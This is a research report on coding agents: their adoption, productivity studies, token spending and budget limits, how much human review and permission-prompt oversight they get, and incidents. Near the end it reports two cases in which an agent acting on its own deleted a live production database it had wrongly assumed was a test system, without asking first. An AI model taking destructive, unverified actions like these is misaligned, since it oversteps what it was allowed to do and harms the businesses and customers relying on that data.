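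By mid-2026, many users had loosened the controls themselves. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in bypass mode, and about half of terminal users had written rules that approved some commands in advance. Those who still saw permission prompts approved 97% of them. Most prompts concern routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that people pay more attention to what the agent intends to do than to each command it runs.

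To test how much protection permission prompts give, Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so engineers might be more careful with a real database.

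Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, and it has a commercial interest in longer runs. But the results also show that approval counts are a poor measure of supervision, because a person who approves a hundred commands without reading them gives the agent about as much autonomy as one who turns the prompts off. The move to auto mode may therefore have removed less human oversight than the change in settings suggests.

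### Coding agents on GitHub

Independent researchers can't see inside private sessions, so they look for traces of agents on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for files that give an agent instructions and for commits, or saved changes, that name an agent as author or co-author. They looked for traces of more than 50 agents.

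An estimated 22.20% to 28.66% of the projects studied had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Younger projects were more likely to use them, but large, mature projects used them at about the same rate as small ones. Commits made with an agent's help were larger than commits made by people alone, and many of them added features or fixed bugs.

Users can turn off some of these traces, which would make the estimate too low. An instruction file may stay in a project long after everyone has stopped using the agent, which would make it too high. More importantly, a commit that names Claude as co-author looks the same whether the programmer approved every edit or let the agent work unattended.

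Pull requests contain more information about supervision. A pull request is a proposed change that others can discuss and alter before someone accepts or rejects it. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) analysed 25,264 pull requests made by Copilot, Codex or Claude Code in 2,361 popular projects between May and July 2025. The median project had only one or two in those three months, and in 42% of projects fewer than 5% of the contributors took part in any.

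Most often, one person oversaw the agent's work, either only reviewing it or also changing the code. Less often, several people were involved. Every arrangement that Raida classified included at least one human reviewer, so the results don't measure how often projects accepted an agent's changes without review. The data is also from a time when agents were weaker and users had less experience with them.

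Public projects may not represent companies well. Volunteers run many of them and can adopt a new tool without asking a security department. These projects may receive pull requests from strangers, which gives maintainers a reason to check agents' work carefully. Companies keep most of their code in private repositories and may require a second engineer to approve each change. These differences could push the figures in either direction. Robbes and colleagues found adoption in projects that belong to established organisations, but only in code those organisations had chosen to publish.

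### What customers are paying for

Token counts don't show how much supervision an agent gets. An engineer who approves each of an agent's forty steps uses as many tokens as one who lets the agent run the same steps unattended. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, found that agents use 80% of its tokens. In the earlier pricing example, an agent run uses 2.1 million tokens and a question uses 2,500. At those rates, agents would reach an 80% share even if customers asked 210 questions for every run they started.

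Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight, according to Anthropic's article on auto mode. The agents try to raise its software's scores on chosen measures and have pull requests ready for review by morning. The article also describes a team at Adobe that uses an agent to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, then has engineers review the finished pull requests. Anthropic chose these examples to promote auto mode, so these customers may be unusual.

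In both cases the agent works without step-by-step approval, but a person reviews its output. If autonomy depends on both the length of a run and its consequences, these agents rate high on length but much lower on consequences. Most buyers probably pay for fast work that people check along the way, while a smaller group pays for long unattended runs that people check at the end. No seller has published how much revenue comes from each group.

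Whether an engineer reviews an agent's finished work matters more for safety than for the argument that enterprise spending drives AI autonomy. Either way, the agent must plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them for hours to have a usable pull request ready by morning. Limited review time may restrict how many of these runs a firm can use, but the firm is still paying for an agent that can work alone.

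## Do coding agents make software teams more productive?

Coding agents probably make many software teams more productive, but by much less than the growth in code suggests. Recent estimates of the rise in code changes per developer range from about 15% to almost 200%. The rise in published releases is closer to 30%, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on profit. Businesses have multiplied their spending on these tools anyway, so either they see gains that researchers can't measure or they have other reasons to pay.

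### METR's first trial

Most early studies found that AI sped programmers up. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which AI assistants raised productivity by 26% on average. Junior developers gained the most, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. Studies of this kind often measure productivity by counting pull requests or lines of code. A developer can raise both without getting more done, by splitting work into smaller pieces or accepting wordier code.

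METR measured time instead, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as faults to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because developers listed the tasks before the coin flip, splitting up the work afterwards couldn't improve the result.

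The developers completed 246 tasks. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer with AI than without it. The plausible range was 2% to 39% longer, so the trial is better evidence that AI slowed these developers down than of the size of the slowdown.

The developers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. Beforehand they expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developer believed it had taken about 80. Outside experts made worse predictions, with those in economics expecting savings of 39% and those in machine learning 38%.

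Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the tool's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, probably because they had knowledge of the project that the AI lacked. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

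Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to small new projects, unfamiliar code or better models. The 19% figure is out of date as a measure of today's agents. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant, because companies often rely on staff to say whether a tool helps. According to *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, a post on the anonymous blog VibecodedThis, technical workers told METR in early 2026 that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. They may be right, but the developers in the first trial were just as sincere when they misjudged AI's effect on their work.

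### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

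METR thinks AI probably sped up the developers in its study by early 2026, but it calls its data "very weak evidence" for how much. The main problem was that more and more developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline.

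Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 80% on the other three. Across all ten, it saves 27.5% of the time, but if the developer keeps those three out of the experiment, the researchers measure a saving of 5%.

The same thing may have happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

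How much this matters depends on assumptions about the missing work. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) raises the overall speedup from about 6% to about 20% by filling in the missing tasks and developers. Its assumptions were deliberately chosen to favour large speedups, so the missing work may not be enough to bring METR's result close to a doubling of speed.

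Agents also make it harder to measure how long a task takes. A developer may start an agent and work on something else while it runs, and several participants found it hard to say how long each task had taken. If two tasks are done in the same hour and each is recorded as taking an hour, the record understates how much the developer got done. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials in which everyone does the same fixed task. A randomised trial remains the best way to show that AI caused a change, but only for people who agree to work without it, and a trial of individual tasks can't show what happens to a whole team.

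### One company's attempt to double its output

Observational studies don't require anyone to give up AI, but researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and set no limit on token use.

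By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. This increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use did not change. If an adopter goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while colleagues go from 20 to 24, the estimated gain from AI is 25%, because 1.5 divided by 1.2 is 1.25.

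The study's main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. Only about 12% came when a developer first used AI, and the rest built up with use. The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. For a single average effect of adoption, the simplest method gave 42%. Two methods that compared adopters only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted AI gave 14% and 18%, and neither figure was statistically significant. These methods may be too strict, since nearly everyone's AI use rose at the same time in early 2026 and they attribute any output gains from that shared rise to other causes.

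Developers don't appear to have reached the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. It's less clear how much the added code was worth. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than those that added features, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or ones that AI had recently introduced.

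The gain also depended on the age of the code. AI raised output by 44% in repositories (where each project's code is stored) created since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. This fits METR's first trial, where experienced developers worked on old, complicated projects. Although the company doubled its output, it had newer projects, unlimited tokens and strong encouragement from management, so the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

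### From code to releases, users and profit

Producing software starts with writing code, but someone also has to combine the changes, review them, publish a new version and find users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several of these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public activity and Microsoft's records of tool use. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately.

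The table shows how much activity had risen 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Interactive agents are those that work alongside a developer. The last column shows Claude Code separately.

| Stage | Code completion | All interactive agents | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 981% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 288% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 199% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 146% |
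| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 49% |
| Releases published | 10% | 20% | 29% |

Agents that work in the background add more commits. With all three kinds of tool, commits rose by about 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Codex users published hardly any more releases than before, but different kinds of developers choose different tools, so this doesn't show that Claude Code is better.

People may adopt a new tool just as they become busier, which would exaggerate its measured effect. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for adopters of interactive agents. Some of the measured gain from agents may therefore come from timing, but probably not most of it.

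They attribute the shrinking gain to code and human effort being complements, so more of one is worth little without more of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human work. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight (a simplification), output is (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3), where c is code and h is human effort. Doubling the code alone then raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

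Review was the main bottleneck at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of human reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the company eventually let software approve some changes without a person.

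A firm short of reviewers gains little from an agent that writes code faster, and much more from one whose work needs less checking. A shortage of reviewers may therefore increase demand for more reliable agents and, with it, demand for more autonomous ones.

Other projects show a similar but uneven drop in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that publish AI research software. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared when every contributor was weighted equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused most of it. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once.

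Demirer and colleagues tracked the number and use of new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number has risen since mid-2025 on all but SourceForge, where it barely changed. Total use of new applications in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four, and a larger share had almost no users. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

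These measures fit hobbyists and small developers better than large firms. A bank's internal program can save money without any downloads, and a company that updates its website every day may never publish a release on GitHub. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't cover software made for businesses or for internal use. Their results show that more code doesn't necessarily lead to much more finished software, but the gain at a typical corporate customer of Claude Code could be larger or smaller than 30%.

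Profit is even harder to observe because a firm's earnings depend on much besides its software. Even surveys of productivity disagree. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) cites an August 2026 study by the consultancy McKinsey in which 25% of organisations reported at least a twofold improvement and 30% reported a decline. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found in 2025 that AI adoption was associated with 98% more accepted changes but only 21% more completed tasks (Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás, *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, 2026). By May 2026, its data covered 22,000 developers, whose review time, bugs and incidents had all grown several times faster than their output, according to the research review *Vibe Coding* (2026).

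### What happens to the code

Bugs and incidents cost money quickly, but hard-to-understand code can slow a team down for years. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects that had adopted agents, mostly in mid-2025, with similar projects that hadn't. An agent was the first visible AI tool in 401 of the adopting projects, while 117 already used an AI code editor or assistant such as Cursor or GitHub Copilot.

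Commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77% in projects where an agent was the first AI tool. In projects that already used an AI editor, commits rose by only 3%, with a margin of error from a 14% fall to a 23% rise. A firm that moves from an AI editor to an agent may therefore gain much less than one that had no AI before. But the projects with editors were also more popular and more active, so their smaller gain may instead reflect the work of coordinating more changes.

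Code quality fell in both groups. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by about 18%, and cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by about 39%. These problems remained even where the extra speed faded. The data ends in November 2025, so it provides little evidence on whether more recent models write cleaner code.

Some teams may avoid part of this added complexity by writing instructions for agents. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) returned to the same projects and looked for files with coding rules or other instructions for agents. Commits rose by 28% to 38% whether or not projects had these files. Among projects where an agent was the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% without the files and 27% with them.

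A few pages of instructions would be an easy way to halve the damage if they caused the difference, but teams that write instructions may be more careful in general. The researchers present the result as a hypothesis to test. Díaz and colleagues estimate that only 21.7% of projects where agents had been active had instructions, specifications or similar aids, compared with 65.3% of the most popular projects.

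The drawbacks of coding agents may be invisible at first because developers don't fully understand what they have built. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. One group had an agent that edited their code, much as in ordinary agent use, while the other had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The agent group finished faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend the game without an agent, the agent group had little advantage left. The students used GPT-4.1, an older model, and professionals might take more care over code they have to maintain.

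He and colleagues found no such damage in the short term. The share of the company's pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly. But that measure misses code that works today and will be hard to change next year. The data in all four large observational studies ends by spring 2026, too early to show any long-term harm from the code or the abilities of models released since.

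### Why firms pay anyway

One reason to pay for coding agents despite mixed evidence is that they cost little compared with engineers. At the company with the doubling target, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer per month in April 2026. Assuming an engineer costs $15,000 a month to employ, the tool pays for itself if that engineer produces about 6% more value. A 20% gain in finished software would more than cover the cost, unless extra review and repairs used up most of the gain.

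The case for spending more each month is weaker. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending per developer rose about 20-fold, from $42, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. That is roughly $45 for each additional pull request, excluding the cost of Cursor and reviewers' time. Some of those pull requests were surely worth far more than $45. But even if the average gain justifies buying the tool, not every additional token is worth its price, and a firm could probably cut its heaviest use without losing much output.

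Firms may also see gains that the studies miss. METR's participants held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most, and Demirer and colleagues couldn't observe internal software. People can use agents to do work that nobody would otherwise have done. At the company He and colleagues studied, managers, many of whom had written little code before, opened 86% more pull requests after adopting AI. If such gains are large, spending should last and probably grow, since firms would lose useful work by cutting back.

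Employees' enthusiasm is less reliable evidence of a productivity gain. The students who understood less of their code still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use. An employee who finds the work more pleasant benefits even if the company paying for the agent gets nothing extra. Spending based on such preferences could continue for as long as nobody asks for better evidence. A company might even be right to keep paying, as it does for comfortable offices, if developers would otherwise leave.

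Other firms are paying for gains they expect later. In data from He and colleagues, developers produced 1.51 times as much after three months with AI, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine, so judging the tool at six months would have missed almost half the gain measured at nine. Similarly, when businesses adopted computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, productivity rose only after they had reorganised work and trained staff.

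It isn't clear whether the later gains come from practice or from better models. He et al. found that output rose with accumulated use but couldn't separate this from the effect of new model releases. In their test, a made-up release date appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer et al. followed people who adopted Claude Code as soon as it came out. These users' gains levelled off under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and rose sharply after Opus 4.5, which suggests that the model mattered more than practice. If practice is the main cause, firms have reason to keep paying even if models stop improving. If better models are the main cause, firms are spending partly because they expect the next release to be better, and a disappointing one could end that spending.

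Competition could keep spending on coding agents high even if the industry as a whole gains nothing. Suppose two firms split a market worth $100, and a $5 tool lets a firm take $10 of sales from a rival that doesn't have it. If both buy the tool, each still has $50 in sales but keeps $45 after paying for it. A firm that stopped alone would save $5 but lose $10 in sales, leaving it with $40. The app stores look somewhat like this, with more applications competing for the same total use. There is little direct evidence that companies buy agents for this reason. If they do, the spending would be hard to reverse, because each firm would wait for its rivals to cut back first.

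Executives' orders to use AI are well documented. He and colleagues report that Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of its staff and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. At the company they studied, output barely changed when the company announced its target, but rose as individual developers took up AI. A mandate can get people to start using a tool that later proves useful, but it doesn't raise output by itself.

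Usage targets are riskier than output targets because employees can meet a usage target by wasting tokens. VibecodedThis, an anonymous blog, reports that Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of token use after employees gamed it, but a single anonymous source is weak evidence. Under usage targets, spending can rise without any gain in productivity, and it can fall as soon as an executive chooses a different measure.

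Low cost and real gains are probably enough to explain why most firms buy coding agents at all, but not easily a 20-fold rise in spending per developer in nine months. That growth probably depends more on targets and hopes for later gains, so it is the spending firms are most likely to cut if budgets tighten.

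## Do costs and failures lead companies to restrain coding agents?

High bills have led many companies to control their spending on coding agents, but few seem to have responded by requiring more human approval of the agents' work. Agents have also destroyed data at customer companies, though there is little sign that this reduced their use. A company can restrain agents by spending less, moving work to cheaper models or requiring more human approval. Only more approval directly limits autonomy, because an agent with a budget or a cheaper model can still work for hours without anyone checking its steps.

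### Budget overruns

Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months (Fortune, 2026). The company had encouraged engineers to use Claude Code as much as possible and ranked teams by usage on an internal leaderboard. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the budget he had expected to need was "blown away already" (Bratton, 2026, *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*). Andrew Macdonald, the chief operating officer, said he couldn't yet connect the extra use to more useful features for customers. He planned to weigh token costs directly against the cost of hiring engineers, according to PYMNTS's *Token Shock Hits Silicon Valley’s Biggest Spenders*.

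The software company Salesforce made a similar mistake with its first token budget, which Newcomer's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ Starts to Fade as Companies Eye Agentic Coding Costs* calls an "almost absurd underestimate". Salesforce now expects to spend $300 million on Anthropic's models in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Salesforce expects to spend $300 million on Anthropic tokens this year*. If its 15,000 engineers accounted for all of that spending, it would come to about $1,670 per engineer per month, roughly twice what He and colleagues found at the company with the doubling target.

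Some of the overspending was waste that companies had encouraged. According to SemiAnalysis, Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some had agents do research for hours just to climb a leaderboard. The leaderboard came down two days after The Information reported the spending. Amazon scrapped one too (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). Salesforce now counts "agentic work units", which are supposed to measure completed work. One of its executives told Axios that he could run up tokens with endless Claude Code loops that led to nothing (*Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"*, 2026).

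Some agents run for hours only to earn their owners a place on a leaderboard. These runs add to the seller's revenue and look like long unattended work, even though nobody wants the results. Some of the growth in spending during early 2026 therefore didn't reflect demand for autonomy, and a company that stops this waste hasn't become more cautious about what agents may do.

### Spending limits

Most of the more than 50 companies that SemiAnalysis interviewed had introduced AI budgets by the summer, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* (2026). Limits ranged from $250 a month per employee to about $2,000 at technology companies such as Workday and Stripe. Uber set a limit of $1,500 a month and considers requests for more case by case. In November, Bloomberg reported that Apple was capping its engineers at $200 a day, according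 to Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*.

The table converts these limits into agent runs at $10 each, the price of the earlier example, assuming 21 working days a month.

| Company | Limit per employee | Runs per working day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple (engineers) | $200 a day | 20 |
| Workday and Stripe | about $2,000 a month | 9 or 10 |
| Uber | $1,500 a month, with exceptions | 7 |
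| Some other companies | $250 or $500 a month | 1 or 2 |

The higher limits would hardly affect an ordinary user and mainly stop extreme use, such as a fleet of agents running all day on the most expensive model. A lower limit might well stop an overnight run halfway. But all these limits restrict how much agents do, and an employee who stays within budget can leave them as unsupervised as before.

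Some spending limits lead managers to discuss costs with employees. At PMG, an American media agency, staff who reach a $50 daily limit more than once may get a larger budget or advice on using other models. The agency's strategy director calls this a "human in the loop moment", though the phrase usually describes a person checking an AI system's actions rather than an employee's spending.

Spending habits differ widely between companies. A developer quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* said colleagues were using a high-effort setting for trivial tasks and that leaders had said budget wasn't the concern for now. At a games studio of about 5,000 people, managers had refused to roll out Claude Code because $200 a month per developer seemed too much. Meta told staff in June that it would limit use but was on track to spend billions on AI this year, according to The Indian Express'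 *Tech workers maxed out their AI use*.

### Making each run cheaper

Salesforce has published the clearest account of a company cutting costs while giving agents more freedom. Salesforce (2026) reports that automatically compressing an agent's history at 200,000 tokens reduced engineering spending on AI by 24.8% over three weeks. Defaulting to cheaper models saved another $864,000 in the first week. At that rate, the savings would reach about $45 million in a year, or 15% of the company's expected bill from Anthropic.

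Compressing an agent's history saves the most on long runs. Suppose each step adds 5,000 tokens to the history and the program resends the whole history every time. An 80-step run then uses about 16.2 million input tokens. If the program shortens the history to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 200,000, the same run uses about 8.3 million. A run of 40 steps or fewer saves nothing, because the history doesn't reach 200,000 tokens until step 40. Compression therefore makes long runs cheaper relative to short ones, which gives a company more reason to use them, as long as shortening the history doesn't remove important instructions.

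Salesforce was encouraging longer runs at the same time. It ranks engineers' use of agents on a nine-stage scale that ends in fully trusted autonomous operation, and it wants every engineer at stage six or higher. Some of its engineers built a program for managing fleets of agents without constant monitoring and, on their own initiative, shared it with the whole organisation. Salesforce sells AI agents and ran its training programme with Anthropic, so it has reasons to present the change as a success. Still, its account shows that a large company can treat cost as a technical problem without restricting agents' autonomy.

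Uber has described its savings similarly. In August Naga wrote that four times as many employees were using the most capable AI tools and that the cost per token had fallen. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that Naga credited caching, a different default model and a display that showed engineers their hourly costs. Naga said Uber had not restricted access, which is hard to reconcile with the $1,500 limit unless he meant only that anyone could use the tools. He didn't disclose total use either. With four times as many users, Uber's bill would have fallen only if average spending per user had dropped by more than three quarters.

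### Price cuts and cheaper models

Companies can also save money because sellers have lowered their prices. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026 and that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. It also reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

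Cheaper tokens have not lowered spending so far. Rogelberg cites a study by the consultancy Bain in which the price of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. Customers therefore spent about 2.75 times as much, for 5.5 times as many tokens. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Spending doesn't always rise when prices fall, but even a company with a fixed budget gets more tokens for the same money, so its agents do more work.

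Open models have gained share of traffic faster than share of spending. On Vercel, a platform where developers build and run applications, they processed more than half of all text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. But Anthropic, whose models are closed, still received nearly two thirds of the spending. That left open models with a little over a third at most, so closed models must have cost about twice as much per token on average, and probably more. Vercel's traffic covers many kinds of software, not just coding agents, and coding may be slower to switch to open models because mistakes in long tasks are expensive.

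Switching to an open model may reduce autonomy slightly, because a weaker model can't work alone for as long. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months, so a company that switches today may get about as much autonomy as it had from the best models in the summer. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete, have been doubling in about the same period. An open model might therefore manage tasks roughly half as long as the best closed one, though this is a rough guess because the two organisations measure different things.

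Many companies don't switch completely. The Information's *Cognition's Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* describes large companies that use routers, programs that send only the hardest requests to the most expensive models. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, wants to do this too. Routing leaves Anthropic and OpenAI with only the difficult work, which often needs long runs. Their revenue from such customers may shrink, but a larger share of what remains would pay for autonomy.

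### Anthropic's slower third quarter

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply just after these controls came in. Its revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Growth also slowed in dollars, so the fall in the percentage wasn't only due to the company's larger size. Revenue rose by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion, and by $5.4 billion in the third, to $17.0 billion.

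Spending limits could explain part of this. Uber, Meta and others introduced them in May and June, so the third quarter was the first full quarter with those limits in place. Anthropic depends heavily on its largest customers, so restraint at a few of them could affect the total. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that some analysts blame weaker corporate demand and a price war with OpenAI. It also cites a spring survey in which one in four companies had delayed or cancelled AI projects, though AI projects include far more than coding.

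Anthropic's price cuts explain only a little of its slowdown. The company estimates that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Losing customers to rivals may have reduced revenue more. OpenAI's sales growth accelerated in the same quarter, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, so at least some buyers were still increasing their spending with a rival.

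A shortage of computing capacity is also possible. Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, partly because it bought compute under short-term contracts at much higher prices. It would have had little reason to buy compute this way if it had plenty of spare capacity. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) predicts that the amount of compute Anthropic has bought will eventually limit its growth. But some of the expensive compute may have gone to research, and there is no clear evidence that Anthropic turned paying customers away.

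Summer holidays may have contributed, since engineers on holiday start fewer agents. This is almost impossible to check against the previous year, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue was then only $1.4 billion and its rapid growth would have hidden any seasonal dip.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Three months at that pace would add 48%, about the same as in the third quarter. If demand were saturated, growth should have kept slowing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that investors had lowered their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion. Anthropic passed that level in October. However, one month is a short period, and the company published the figure while it was selling shares.

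OpenAI did much worse in the autumn. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. People familiar with the matter blamed this largely on GPT-6.2, a new model that disappointed users. OpenAI's figure includes revenue from consumers, so on its own it is weak evidence about coding. But it is consistent with customers moving to the best recent model. At Anthropic, more than 80% of one recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old.

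Competition and the timing of new models therefore seem to explain more of the slowdown than saturation does. Spending limits probably contributed, but no published figure separates their effect from that of the other causes. The October rise suggests that customers could still spend more within their budgets or were willing to raise them.

### Two deleted databases

The best-documented case of damage at a customer company happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. An agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a problem with login credentials and, without asking for help, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

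The volume held the company's live data, but the agent assumed it belonged only to the test system and didn't check, according to Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The access key the agent used worked for both systems, and Railway's software carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Because Railway kept the backups on the same volume, one command destroyed the database and its recent backups in nine seconds.

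PocketOS was offline for about 30 hours, according to *Claude-Powered AI Coding Tool Wipes Entire Company Database In Nine Seconds* (Kamel, 2026). It recovered a three-month-old backup and rebuilt later bookings by hand from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, some rental firms couldn't find the bookings of customers who had come to collect their cars. Jer Crane, the founder, blamed Railway's safeguards more than the agent's decision. His public account focused on the suppliers, so it isn't clear what PocketOS changed in its own use of agents.

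A second case, from July 2026, is less well documented but looks very similar. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. The Russian report's title quotes the agent's admission that it was to blame. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov presents the case as a lesson in the risks of giving an agent unlimited rights.

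In both cases the agent confused a test system with a live one. Even with that mistake, an access key that worked only for the test system would have prevented the damage, and a separate backup would have made it much less serious. Human approval might have helped too, but less reliably. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a clearly dangerous command through, and the command at PocketOS may have looked harmless to anyone who also believed the volume was for testing.

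Narrower access reduces autonomy in one sense, because the agent can do less harm, but it doesn't necessarily reduce how long the agent works alone. A company that has blocked an agent from its live database may feel comfortable letting it run in the test system all night.

### Who pays for the damage

When a coding agent causes damage, the customer usually bears the loss. Contracts for business software commonly exclude liability for lost data and lost profits, and cap any other claim at about what the customer paid over the previous year. Under these terms, a start-up that had paid $2,400 for a coding agent and lost $200,000 of business could recover at most $2,400 from the seller. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap, and courts in some countries won't enforce every exclusion.

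A case like PocketOS is harder still because it involves several suppliers. Cursor provided the agent, Anthropic the model and Railway the cloud service, and each could argue that another supplier, or the customer's own choice of access rights, caused the loss. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Crane said he had contacted lawyers. Anthropic has warned investors that its models could behave in unintended or misaligned ways, but under terms of this kind most of the cost of an accident falls on whoever gave the agent access to the data.

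This gives customers a strong reason to be careful and sellers a weaker one. A seller mainly risks its reputation and future sales, and that risk is greatest if buyers can tell whose product failed.

### Whether failures reduce use

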